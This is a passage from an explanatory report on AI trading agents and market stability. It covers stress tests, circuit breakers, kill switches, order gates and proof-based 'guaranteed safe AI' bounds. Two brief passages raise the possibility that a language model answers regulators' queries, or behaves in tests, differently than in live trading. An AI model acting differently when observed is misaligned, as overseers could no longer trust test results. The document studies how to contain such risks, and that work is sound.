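Fast programs reduce this problem. A computer could search thousands of scenarios for the most damaging ones, as in adaptive stress testing, and could combine events that no committee would have put together. But it could only search among the kinds of event its designers built into the simulator. If the simulator didn't include repo lending, for example, no search would find a scenario in which banks stop lending in the repo market.

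### The debate in Britain

Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that on 20 January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee called for the Bank of England and the FCA to start running AI stress tests to help firms prepare for shocks that automated systems cause.

The Bank's deputy governor replied in April, agreeing that stress tests and scenario analysis were "valuable tools" (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She described two separate kinds of work. One examines how investment in AI and its wider use could affect the economy and financial markets, and will feed into the Bank's stress tests. The other uses simulations to study when AI trading agents might herd, buying or selling together and making a crisis worse.

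The simulations are more relevant to run-away loops. Breeden added that they might explore how to write public policy aims into an agent's objectives. For example, an agent could lose points for selling heavily into a falling market. This might help if every firm adopted the penalty, but a firm that adopted it alone would leave its customers holding falling shares while rivals sold.

Breeden set no date for a stress test of AI trading. Bruce reported for Reuters that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", but criticised the finance ministry for moving slowly on the suppliers of AI. The Bank had a reasonable case for starting with simulations, since few firms were letting AI trade on its own and it would have had little to ask in a survey of their plans. But simulations take time to build, and waiting until such trading is common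 would leave little time to act on the results.

One of these simulations is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an agent-based model in which some asset managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. Under controlled conditions, researchers will compare how the two groups divide money among investments. They will study how the language models interpret information and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

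Fixed-rule managers provide a useful baseline. If they and the language-model managers sell together after the same news, the cause may be the news or the limits rather than the language models. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, which is impossible in a real market. But choosing a portfolio is slower than trading by the second, so a calm result would be weak evidence about the risk of a flash crash. The results will also depend on the models, prompts and fixed rules that the researchers choose.

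The project was still under way when the BIS last updated its description, on 4 June 2026, which gives no results. The BIS says the project will provide a reusable foundation for later work. That may be more valuable than any single finding, because the central banks could put new models into the same market as they appear.

A full exercise with real firms may follow. The Bank of England suggested in April 2025 that future system-wide exercises might explore AI, but the next one it took up concerned private markets, according to its *Financial Stability Report* (2025). In November 2026 the Bank reported that it was adapting its tests to threats that advanced AI makes possible, although that passage mainly concerned cyber attacks and technology failures.

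### Querying private systems directly

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has proposed letting financial authorities query private firms' AI systems directly to get around some of the secrecy. In a column that appeared in Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025), he argued that AI differs from earlier technology because it makes decisions instead of only informing the people who make them. He concluded that central banks should make the study of AI a core task of their financial stability divisions and not leave it to their computing or data departments.

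A regulator could use such a connection to automate an exercise like the Bank's. It would send every firm's system the same hypothetical fall in prices and ask what the system would buy or sell. It would then add up the answers, work out the new prices, and send those back for another round. The firms would not have to reveal their code, and the regulator would always be testing the version in use that day.

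Suppose the systems' replies add up to £300 million of bond sales after a 1% fall in corporate bond prices. If the regulator estimates that each £1 billion of sales lowers prices by 2%, these sales would lower prices by a further 0.3 × 2 = 0.6%, which is a loop gain of 0.6. No firm could calculate this figure alone, but a regulator who saw it rise from 0.6 to 0.8 over several months could ask firms to sell more slowly or hold less of the same bonds before a crisis began.

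The answers would be less reliable if firms or their systems could tell a query from a real price. A firm might connect a more cautious copy of its system, and a language model might answer differently when a regulator asks. Regulators could compare each firm's answers with what it sold the next time prices fell, but this would work well only for small falls, because large ones are rare. Foreign firms that trade in the same markets might also refuse to connect.

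The other half of the calculation, the price impact, is harder to obtain because it rises when buyers withdraw. The regulator could also query the buyers that are AI systems. For the rest, it would have to ask people how much they would buy in a panic, as the Bank did in 2023.

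## Trading halts: a safeguard that can feed the loop

An exchange can halt trading when prices have fallen far enough without knowing who would sell in a panic or who would buy. It needs a measure of the price, a threshold and control of its own trading system. The ESMA working paper *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020) defines circuit breakers as mechanisms that monitor the market continuously and halt trading as soon as a price or an index passes a preset level.

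Trading halts avoid much of what makes testing hard, because nobody has to predict which rivals an agent will meet or which crisis will come. A halt after a 7% fall works the same way whether a fake headline, a faulty server or a large sale of futures caused it. During the halt, nobody on that exchange can trade on the latest price, which delays the next round of reactions there.

But traders know about the halt too, and they may change their behaviour because of it.

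### Four trading days in China

The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% between June and August 2015. That September, the China Securities Regulatory Commission spent two weeks consulting the public on a market-wide halt, which it introduced on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% from its previous close, trading in shares and index futures would stop for 15 minutes. A 7% move would end trading for the day.

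Monday 4 January was the first trading day under the new rule. The times given here come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. The index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., and trading stopped for 15 minutes. By 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7% and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January the index fell past the 5% and 7% thresholds at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so investors could trade for about 13 minutes instead of the usual four hours.

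The regulator suspended the trading-halt mechanism starting that Friday. Its spokesman said, "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (Lee and Shen, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016).

Traders saw no major technical problems on the first day, according to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*. A test that fed fake prices to the exchanges' computers would therefore have passed, but it could not have shown how investors with real money would behave as the index approached the 5% threshold. Economists had tested halts on people in a laboratory experiment by 2001, but Chinese investors had never traded under these thresholds.

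Investors had another reason to sell that week besides the halt. A ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, and some analysts expected more than 1 trillion yuan of shares to reach the market, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Jian and colleagues observed no major economic news during the four days, but investors had known about the end of the ban for months and could have been selling ahead of it.

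The thresholds were also only two percentage points apart. Suppose the index moves at random, with a standard deviation of 3% a day. When trading resumed on 4 January, 93 of the day's 240 trading minutes remained, so the standard deviation for the rest of the day was 3 × √(93/240), or about 1.9%. The index then had about a 28% chance of falling another two points at some moment before the close, even if nobody reacted to the halt. With six points between the thresholds, the chance would have been about 0.1%.

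The speed of the fall is harder to explain by chance. On the same assumptions, the index would lose two points within six minutes only about once in 40,000 attempts. Bell-curve estimates can badly understate how often large moves happen, as they did in August 2007, but this one still suggests that investors were in an unusual hurry to sell.

### The magnet effect

One explanation for the hurry is the magnet effect, in which traders sell early because they expect a halt to stop them from selling later, and their selling brings the halt closer. Suppose the market is down 4%, trading halts at 5%, and many funds want to sell some shares before the evening. Each further fall of 0.1 percentage points leads two funds to sell immediately, and each sale lowers the price by 0.06 points. A fall of 0.1 points therefore causes another of 0.12, so the loop gain is 1.2 and the market falls to the threshold.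 Without the halt, the funds might have spread the same sales over the afternoon, which would have given buyers time to arrive.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that this can happen even if nobody panics. In its model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's value will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. This is safe for the optimists as long as they can sell when the price falls. If a halt stops them from selling for the rest of the day, the shares might lose so much value that the optimists cannot repay their loans. They therefore have to sell all the shares they bought with borrowed money by the time a halt begins, and the pessimists will buy only at a price they think fair. When the price reaches the threshold that triggers the halt, it reflects only the pessimists' opinion, however little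 money they have.

In the main example, the company's value has a standard deviation of 3% a day, trading stops for the rest of the day after a 5% fall, and the optimists own 90% of the wealth. Without a halt, the volatility of the share price never rises much above 3.2% a day. With one, it reaches 6% if the price falls to the threshold a quarter of the way through the day. If the price gets there three-quarters of the way through, volatility reaches only 4.5%, because investors face a shorter wait. The halt does make gaps of more than 6.5% between the day's highest and lowest prices rarer, but it makes gaps of 4.5% to 6.5% more common.

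The result depends partly on how the company's value can move while the market is closed. These figures come from a model in which it can fall by any amount. Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which it moves in small steps and cannot fall below a certain level, so optimists can safely keep some of their loans. In that version, halts still raised volatility when the optimists owned 30% or 60% of the wealth, but lowered it when they owned 90%, the share in the main example.

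The model also starts from a market without panics or false rumours, which are much of the reason for having halts. It is therefore better for studying the harm a halt does than for judging whether the benefits outweigh that harm.

A regulator choosing a threshold for a trading halt might count how often the market fell by 5% in the past. Chen and colleagues warn that this can badly underestimate how often a new halt will trigger, because the old prices came from traders who had no halt to anticipate. A fund makes the same mistake when it backtests a strategy on prices its own trades could not affect.

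The evidence from China gives the magnet effect some support. Jian and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in the minute-by-minute price of CSI 300 futures. They found 13 jumps in the 2,700 minutes of trading before the halt rule took effect (0.5%) and 10 in the 624 minutes under it (1.6%). Jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold, while ordinary volatility did not rise. Ten jumps in four days is a small sample. But in a comparison period without the rule, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt, the number of jumps did not clearly depend on the index's distance from the threshold.

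*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the model, adds American evidence from E-mini trades between 2013 and 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared a halt, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, though a market that has just lost 6% would usually be turbulent anyway.

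### The American thresholds

China's experience had an American precedent. The United States introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and first used them on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow Jones index was down 350 points (about 4.5%), and resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the index was down 550 points (about 7.1%), and the market closed early. In percentage terms, these two thresholds were almost the same as those China chose 18 years later.

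American regulators then widened the thresholds, so much that a fall of 9.2% in the Dow on 6 May 2010 did not trigger a halt. Many people thought afterwards that a halt would have been better, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), and regulators narrowed the thresholds again. The current American rule, in force since 2013, follows the S&P 500:

| Fall from previous close | United States | China, January 2016 |
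|---|---|---|
| 5% | No halt | 15 minutes |
| 7% | 15 minutes | Rest of the day |
| 13% | 15 minutes | Closed already |
| 20% | Rest of the day | Closed already |

After the first American halt, the market can fall another 13 percentage points before trading stops for the day, compared with two in China. This gives American investors less reason to rush to sell when trading resumes. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that China needed wider thresholds than the United States because its share prices normally move more. Chen also said that regulators had designed halts largely through "intuition and trial and error".

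A separate rule for single shares, NYSE's *LULD Plan* ("limit up-limit down"), has exchanges prevent trades outside a price band around each share's recent average. If the average is $100 and the band is 5% either way, nobody can trade the share below $95. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses. The band moves with the average, so a gradual fall may never reach its edge, as in Wang and Saxena's fake-headline crashes.

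The bands seem to have helped with sudden falls. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, 2017) found that large, short-lived price swings were less common under the bands than before exchanges had any such rule for single shares, though the market had also changed in other ways between the two periods.

### Nearly 1,300 pauses in one day

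These rules were in force on Monday 24 August 2015, when investors rushed to sell at the start of trading. The index fund SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. Five minutes later it had risen above its opening price. Exchanges paused trading in single securities 1,278 times that day, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

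The market-wide halt never triggered, although SPY had fallen more than 7%, because the halt depends on the S&P 500 index, which was partly out of date. The SEC explained this in a research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. If half of an index by value has fallen 8% and the other half still carries Friday's prices, the index shows a fall of only 4%. The official S&P 500 never fell more than 5.2% that day. A halt can work without a forecast, but it needs accurate prices, which are hardest to get when the market is in trouble.

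The late openings may also have contributed to the falls in fund prices, because traders could not easily value a fund while many of the shares it held were not trading. InvestmentNews linked the steep falls to this, but noted that a fund holding Nasdaq shares swung wildly even though all of those shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the funds' trading pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of buy and sell offers.

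One pause was often not enough. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds. Its detailed figures show that trading paused in 90 of them (the covering memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number without a pause). Trading paused more than four times in 50 funds, and 11 times in one.

The analysis also compares three funds that held the same shares, since all of them track the S&P 500. Two stayed close to the price of the futures. Trading in the third paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for the other two. This doesn't prove that the pauses caused the trouble, since a fund already in trouble is more likely to have one. Either way, a tester who had studied one of the steadier funds would have learned little about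 the third.

Some pauses also interrupted the recovery. About 60% came while prices were rising from their lows, according to *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015). In January 2017 the SEC approved new rules for reopening trading after a pause.

### March 2020

The market-wide halt took effect four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread. Each time, the S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index never reached the 13% threshold during trading.

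Researchers disagree about whether the halts helped. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that share prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, but that investors also traded more and bought more of the worst-hit shares. It concluded that the halts were stabilising on balance. Global Trading's *Circuit breakers effective tool to manage volatility* reported on a World Federation of Exchanges study, which found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The federation represents the exchanges that operate the halts, so it has an interest in finding that they work.

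The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, however, described falls that sped up as the market approached the threshold. Chen thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts, because the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared them and investors had good reason to sell at the start of a pandemic.

Four halts within ten days, all in one crisis, cannot settle this, because nobody can rerun those days without the halts. They do show that a halt does not always end as it did in China. The market did not reach the next threshold on any of the four days, perhaps because that threshold was six percentage points away.

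### What a halt can guarantee

A halt can provide a strong but limited guarantee within one exchange. If the exchange's software rejects every trade below $95, then whatever the traders' programs do, nobody can sell there for a cent, as some investors did on 6 May 2010. The guarantee depends only on the exchange's own software and prices, which the exchange can check, whereas a trading firm's safety depends on rivals it cannot inspect.

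A halt can also limit how fast prices fall, though they may still fall a long way. Suppose an exchange pauses trading in a share for five minutes after every 5% fall. The share can fall this way at most 12 times in an hour, so if it starts at $100, it cannot end the hour below about $54. That is a loss of almost half, but buyers would have had 11 pauses in which to notice that the share had become cheap.

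Daily losses add up in the same way even when they are limited. A market that closes after every 7% fall can still lose more than half its value in ten trading days. Share prices fell 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen between the end of December 2015 and 7 January 2016, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank.

Selling can resume after any halt, as it did in 1997 and in China. One exchange also cannot stop people from selling elsewhere, and on 6 May 2010 many shares collapsed after the pause in E-mini futures. An investor who needs cash and cannot sell shares may sell bonds instead. Even coordinated halts leave gaps. The trading firm Optiver thought the March 2020 halts worked well, but pointed out in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the American rules do not coordinate share and futures markets outside regular trading hours.

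Halts may also keep trouble in one share from spreading to others. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending a share might not improve trading in that share, but helped to protect others when the market was falling. Whether selling moves elsewhere or dies down probably depends on why people are selling. A halt is more useful when they are reacting to a false rumour, which someone can correct in 15 minutes, than when they have to repay a loan by the evening.

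### Halts for AI agents

Sarah Breeden raised the question of new safeguards of this kind for AI in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, in June 2026. She warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. Regulators therefore now also had to consider whether the financial system could "observe and contain" what the models did together, as well as whether each firm could use its models well.

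Breeden suggested that the Bank of England could use its simulations to explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Some reports made this sound more definite, as in Computer Weekly's headline *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. TNW's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) noted that she had proposed no specific rules.

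According to TNW, the worry behind the speech was that AI agents could turn a fall into a rout before anyone has time to intervene. An employee who notices strange selling may have to call a manager, who may have to call the exchange. An automatic halt doesn't require these calls. It also works if an agent behaves differently in live trading than it did in tests, a possibility Breeden mentioned too.

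Each European firm must have a kill switch for its own orders. A switch for AI agents alone would have to stop many firms' agents at once while people went on trading. Its effect would depend on whether the agents were selling more than they bought. Suppose investors are selling 1,000 shares a second and buying 700. If agents account for 800 of the sales and 300 of the purchases, switching them off leaves people buying 200 more shares a second than they sell. If agents account for 300 of the sales and 600 of the purchases, switching them off doubles the excess of sales from 300 to 600. A regulator would need to work out within seconds which case it faced.

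Agents might also learn to anticipate halts, much as Goldstein's speculators learned to exploit trend followers. They could discover that prices drop just before a halt and sell earlier, which would produce a magnet effect faster than human traders could. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), the magnet effect was weaker when volatility triggered the halt instead of a price level. Chen similarly advised regulators to look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly.

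Regulators could try such designs on simulated agents first. They would have to tell the agents about the halt, or let them trade under it long enough to learn, because agents unaware of the threshold would not produce the magnet effect. The simulation would also have to include human investors, whose trading closed the Chinese market twice in four days without language models being involved.

The right length for a halt may also differ for AI agents. Fifteen minutes gives people time to read the news and find money to buy with, but an agent that decides every four minutes will reach the same decision three or four times. If it was selling because of a false headline, it will start selling again when trading resumes, unless someone has corrected the headline or switched the agent off.

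## Proof instead of testing: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

An exchange whose software rejects every trade below $95 can rule out such trades without testing how traders will behave near that price. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed seeking similar assurance for AI systems whose failures could do serious harm. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a proof that it cannot break a stated rule, or with a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will.

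"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" uses bridge engineering as an example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut failures to less than 0.4% a decade. The paper argues that testing alone cannot make AI similarly reliable, because every evaluation assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. Random variation and adversarial search weaken that assumption but do not remove it. It also argues that powerful AI will probably create new situations, so developers should assume that the inputs will change.

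### World model, specification and verifier

The guarantee has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For a trading agent, it might state how far each sale lowers the price and how many shares people buy when the price is low. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for example that the price never falls more than 5% below the share's value. The European rule against contributing to disorder could serve as a specification only if somebody defined disorder in numbers. The verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

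Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10:

| Level | Method | Possible version for a trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | Try a few falling prices |
| 2 | Standardised tests | Give every firm's agent the same scenarios |
| 3 | Random tests from a template | Vary the size and speed of the fall |
| 4–5 | Automated search for failures; level 5 also uses the system's internal states | Choose each scenario according to the agent's last response |
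| 6–7 | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever; level 7 looks first where failures seem likeliest | Search all possible price histories, starting with crashes |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time | State what share of price histories the search has missed |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which a proof can bring to zero | Prove that no price history makes the agent break its limit |
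| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | Prove it on one page |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verification levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. A higher level does not mean that the verification covers more of the market, because other traders are part of the world model. A level 9 proof about an agent trading alone could therefore miss a crash that a level 1 test with a few hundred copies of the agent would reveal.

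### A proof for one agent

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, each share bought or sold normally moves the price by $0.0004. Suppose a gate sits between one agent in this market and the exchange. The gate is a short conventional program that rejects any order that could take the agent's holding below zero or above 300 shares, counting orders still waiting at the exchange as already filled. The holding then stays between 0 and 300 shares, whatever the agent reads or decides. This is true in any market, so the proof needs no world model.

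Proving a limit on how far the agent can move the price does require a model of how trades affect the price. If price impact is constant at $0.0004 per share, the agent's total effect depends only on the net change in its holding, which is never more than 300 shares. The agent can therefore move the price by at most 300 × $0.0004, or 12 cents, however long it trades.

But price impact in this market can rise fivefold, to $0.002 a share. An agent that buys 300 shares on a calm day raises the price by 12 cents, and if it sells them during a panic, it lowers the price by 60 cents. It then holds no shares, and the price is 48 cents lower than at the start. The agent can repeat this, so the position cap no longer limits how far it can push the price down.

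A cap on the order rate fixes this. If the gate lets the agent trade at most 300 shares in any five minutes, it can trade at most 600 in ten minutes, and its direct effect over that time is at most 600 × $0.002, or $1.20. This loose bound holds for every headline, prompt and language model, but it doesn't include other traders' reactions.

The gate itself is simple enough to check completely. If it handles one order at a time, there are 301 possible holdings and 601 possible orders to buy or sell up to 300 shares, which makes 180,901 combinations. A computer can test them all in less than a second, and because this covers every possible input, the test is a proof.

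Few trading agents have such gates. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) found that only four of the 22 systems it examined, in which language models can place orders for options, enforce a maximum loss before a trade, although software can calculate an order's worst loss at expiry exactly. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, found that researchers often mention position limits and kill switches but rarely describe them in enough detail for others to reproduce. Position and loss limits are worth having even without a proof. They cut the average fall after Wang and Saxena's fake headline from 9.6% to 3.6%.

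*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a gate for an AI agent that sets prices. The gate rejects any price above $150 and any rise of more than 50% in a week. A model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, covered 7.6 million distinct states.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes letting an order reach the market only if Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can prove that the order respects a given limit. A compliance officer writes the limit in English, and an AI system translates it into Lean. Rashie expects the check to be fast enough for trading, citing an average of five microseconds in an Amazon system that controls access permissions.

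Rashie acknowledges that translating the rules into Lean is the weak point. One sample rule forbids trades of more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If the Lean version checks each order separately, an agent can send twenty orders of 9% each, and Lean will correctly prove that every one complies.

*Vibe-Trading* (2026) relies on tests instead. Its system passed all 250 cases, which paired actions it must allow with similar ones it must block. That is good evidence for a small program with clear rules, but testing is near the bottom of the ladder.

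### A proof for the whole market

Adding up the limits for single agents does not give a useful limit for the market. Four hundred agents with 300 shares each can sell 120,000 shares. If each share sold lowers the price by $0.002, the price would fall by $240, but a share is worth only $100. The calculated drop is so large because it leaves out buyers.

*Prediction Arena* (2026) was a live trial of AI agents on prediction markets. Each agent could put at most 15% of its account into one market, and the organisers reasoned that the agents' combined trades were too small to move prices. This reasoning was sensible for a small trial, but it would not support a guarantee for thousands of accounts.

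Wang and Saxena's value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Let d be the shortfall in dollars, S the most that everyone else together can sell in a second, and λ the price impact. Leaving aside the small random movements, the shortfall one second later is at most

d + λ(S − 80d) = (1 − 80λ)d + λS.

If d is no more than S/80 now, and λ is no more than 1/80 of a dollar, the right-hand side is at most

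(1 − 80λ)S/80 + λS = S/80.

So a price that starts at $100 never falls by more than S/80 dollars. The condition on λ leaves a wide margin, because 1/80 of a dollar is more than six times the highest impact in the simulation.

Suppose a gate limits each of 200 agents to selling one share a second. Together they can sell at most 200 shares a second, so they cannot push the price down by more than $2.50, whatever they read. Without gates, 200 agents crashed this market in 92% of runs after the fake headline.

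The proof requires every seller to have a cap. With 400 agents, the limit becomes $5, which Wang and Saxena counted as a crash. If a seller without a gate also sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, the limit for 200 agents rises to about $11.70. The proof also requires a minimum amount of buying. If half the value traders leave, the limit for 200 agents doubles to $5, and if they all leave, there is no limit.

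An exception that protects one owner can invalidate the proof. In *AllPath* (2026), a trading agent already in use, order-value caps never block the closing of an option position, because a gate that stops its owner from leaving a losing trade is also dangerous. This exception makes sense for a single account, but most sales in a panic close positions. If all 200 gates exempted such sales from the limit of one share a second, the $2.50 bound would no longer hold.

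### The small-gain theorem

No published formula describes how buyers in a real market behave. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, has a result called the small-gain theorem that needs only an upper limit on how strongly each part of the loop responds to the others.

Let x be the largest percentage fall so far. Suppose that traders sell at most a + kx shares, where a covers sales for other reasons, such as news, and k limits how much they sell for each 1% fall. If an outside shock lowers the price by s, and each share sold lowers it by at most λ percent, then

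x ≤ s + λ(a + kx).

Moving the terms in x to one side gives

x ≤ (s + λa) / (1 − λk), provided that λk is below 1.

The product λk is an upper limit on the loop gain. This limit holds however the traders decide, even if they change their programs every day, as long as they stay within a and k. For the 200 agents in the earlier example, λk is 0.8. If they may also sell 100,000 shares for other reasons, which lowers the price by 0.2%, a 1% shock can become at most a 6% fall. If λk is 1 or more, the theorem gives no limit on the fall.

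The same steps work for different kinds of systems. *Stability, Gain, and Robustness in Quantum Feedback Networks* uses them to show that signals circulating between quantum devices stay bounded. *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (2026) derives a related condition for a market model in which some traders follow price trends and others bet against them. These traders cannot destabilise the price if their reactions and their effect on prices are weak enough. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails its condition may still be stable.

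Checking products one at a time can miss feedback between them. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (Woo, 2026) simulated leveraged funds on two related shares. A move in either share caused a further move 0.35 times as large in that share (its loop gain) and 0.30 times as large in the other, so when both fell by 1%, the next round lowered each by 0.65%. The safety threshold was a loop gain of 0.5. A monitor that checked each share separately passed the system in every run, while one that included the links between the shares failed it in every run.

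Even a gain below 1 may be too high if the loop repeats daily. Leveraged funds trade near the close in proportion to the day's price movement, which pushes the closing price too far. Other traders correct a share θ of the error overnight, and the funds react to that correction the next day. In Woo's model, each day's error is

1 − θ/(1 − g)

times the previous day's. Woo took θ as 0.88 and the gain for the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix in 2026 as 0.61, which makes the factor about −1.26. The error changes direction every day and grows by about a quarter. To prevent this, g would have to stay below 0.56.

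Researchers can estimate these gains because leveraged funds must follow a public formula. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) puts the gain at 0.03 to 0.10 for most of the American shares it covers and 0.22 for MicroStrategy, a company that holds Bitcoin. AI agents follow no such public formula, so someone would have to either impose k on them through gates or measure it.

### Is the world model good enough?

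The main objection to such proofs is that the world model has to cover other people's programs, which are private and keep changing. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to write a sufficiently accurate model of the world economy entirely by hand, and suggest that AI could help to write one. Their approach does not rely on predicting what everybody will do, because the model can allow each person a range of behaviour and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of it. For example, the proof for the cap of one share a second holds whether an agent sells constantly or never.

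A conservative over-approximation, meaning a range wider than necessary, makes the proof more reliable but restricts selling more. If the proof had to keep the $2.50 limit even when three-quarters of the value traders left, each of the 200 agents could sell only one share every four seconds. An owner with 300 shares would need 20 minutes to sell them all, even if the bad news were true. If the proof had to allow for all the value traders leaving, the gates would have to block every sale.

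Using a best estimate instead of a worst case is risky even if the estimate is usually accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that a system searching for a good plan tends to choose actions whose results its model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an agent compares 100 ways to sell, all of which would lower the price by 0.5%. Its estimates of the drop are right on average but range from 0.3% to 0.7%. It will choose a plan with an estimate of 0.3%, and so underestimate the drop by 0.2 percentage points.

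Dalrymple and colleagues also propose accounting for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε on any day, a proof that covers n days holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 78% for a year of 250 trading days. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 25,000. By the rule of three, establishing that from experience alone would take 75,000 trading days, or 300 years, without a model error, so the proof has moved the problem of rare events from the agent to the model.

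Their other safeguard is a monitor that checks the model's assumptions while the system runs and hands control to a simpler backup system if those assumptions fail. They point out that some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot just be switched off. In the simulated market, a monitor could count how many shares the value traders were buying and lower the agents' caps when buying weakened. It would have to be fast, because if every value trader left and the monitor took ten seconds to react, 200 agents could sell 2,000 shares and lower the price by $4. A proof can allow for a known delay, but the backup also has to be safe for the market, and a backup that stopped the agents from trading would also stop them from buying.

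Some critics think the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a strong argument for writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. The researchers add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker for market crashes, which can happen without a plan. In May 2010, ordinary trading programs took part in a crash that nobody involved seems to have foreseen.

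### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) proves a limit on gatekeepers that read a program's code and decide whether it may run. A gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the program and watching it. But no gatekeeper that needs checkable evidence for its decisions can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one, even when the rule is as simple as "never perform this forbidden action".

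One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so clearing it would amount to proving the conjecture. More generally, a gatekeeper that could clear all safe programs could also identify which programs never stop running, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can do that.

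Another program, written to defeat a particular gatekeeper, performs the forbidden action if the gatekeeper clears it and otherwise does nothing. A reliable gatekeeper never clears this program, so the program never acts. It is therefore safe, but the gatekeeper has failed to approve it. Whether a program performs the forbidden action within a set time limit can be determined, but a checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them would. Such hard cases seem to arise rarely by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every program that Pérez-Acle could determine was unsafe.

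The theorem does not affect the 300-share cap. A gate that enforces the cap compares each order with the limit when the order arrives, which takes one addition and one comparison and requires no prediction of what the agent will do. Pérez-Acle includes this kind of run-time monitoring among the methods that remain possible, along with time limits and lists that approve only some of the safe programs. The theorem does rule out a regulator's service that could read the code of any trading program and certify all the harmless ones.

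The minimum level of buying is harder to guarantee because it requires traders to act. Pérez-Acle showed that no general method can confirm either compliance with or violation of a duty to respond eventually. A deadline helps, since if a trader promises to buy within one second and does not, anyone can see the violation once that second has passed. But because a gate can only block a sale, it cannot supply the missing buyer's money.

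Pérez-Acle also assumes that the gatekeeper can read the program. A trading firm cannot read its rivals' programs, so it could not predict the market even if all code were easy to analyse.

### What has been built since 2024

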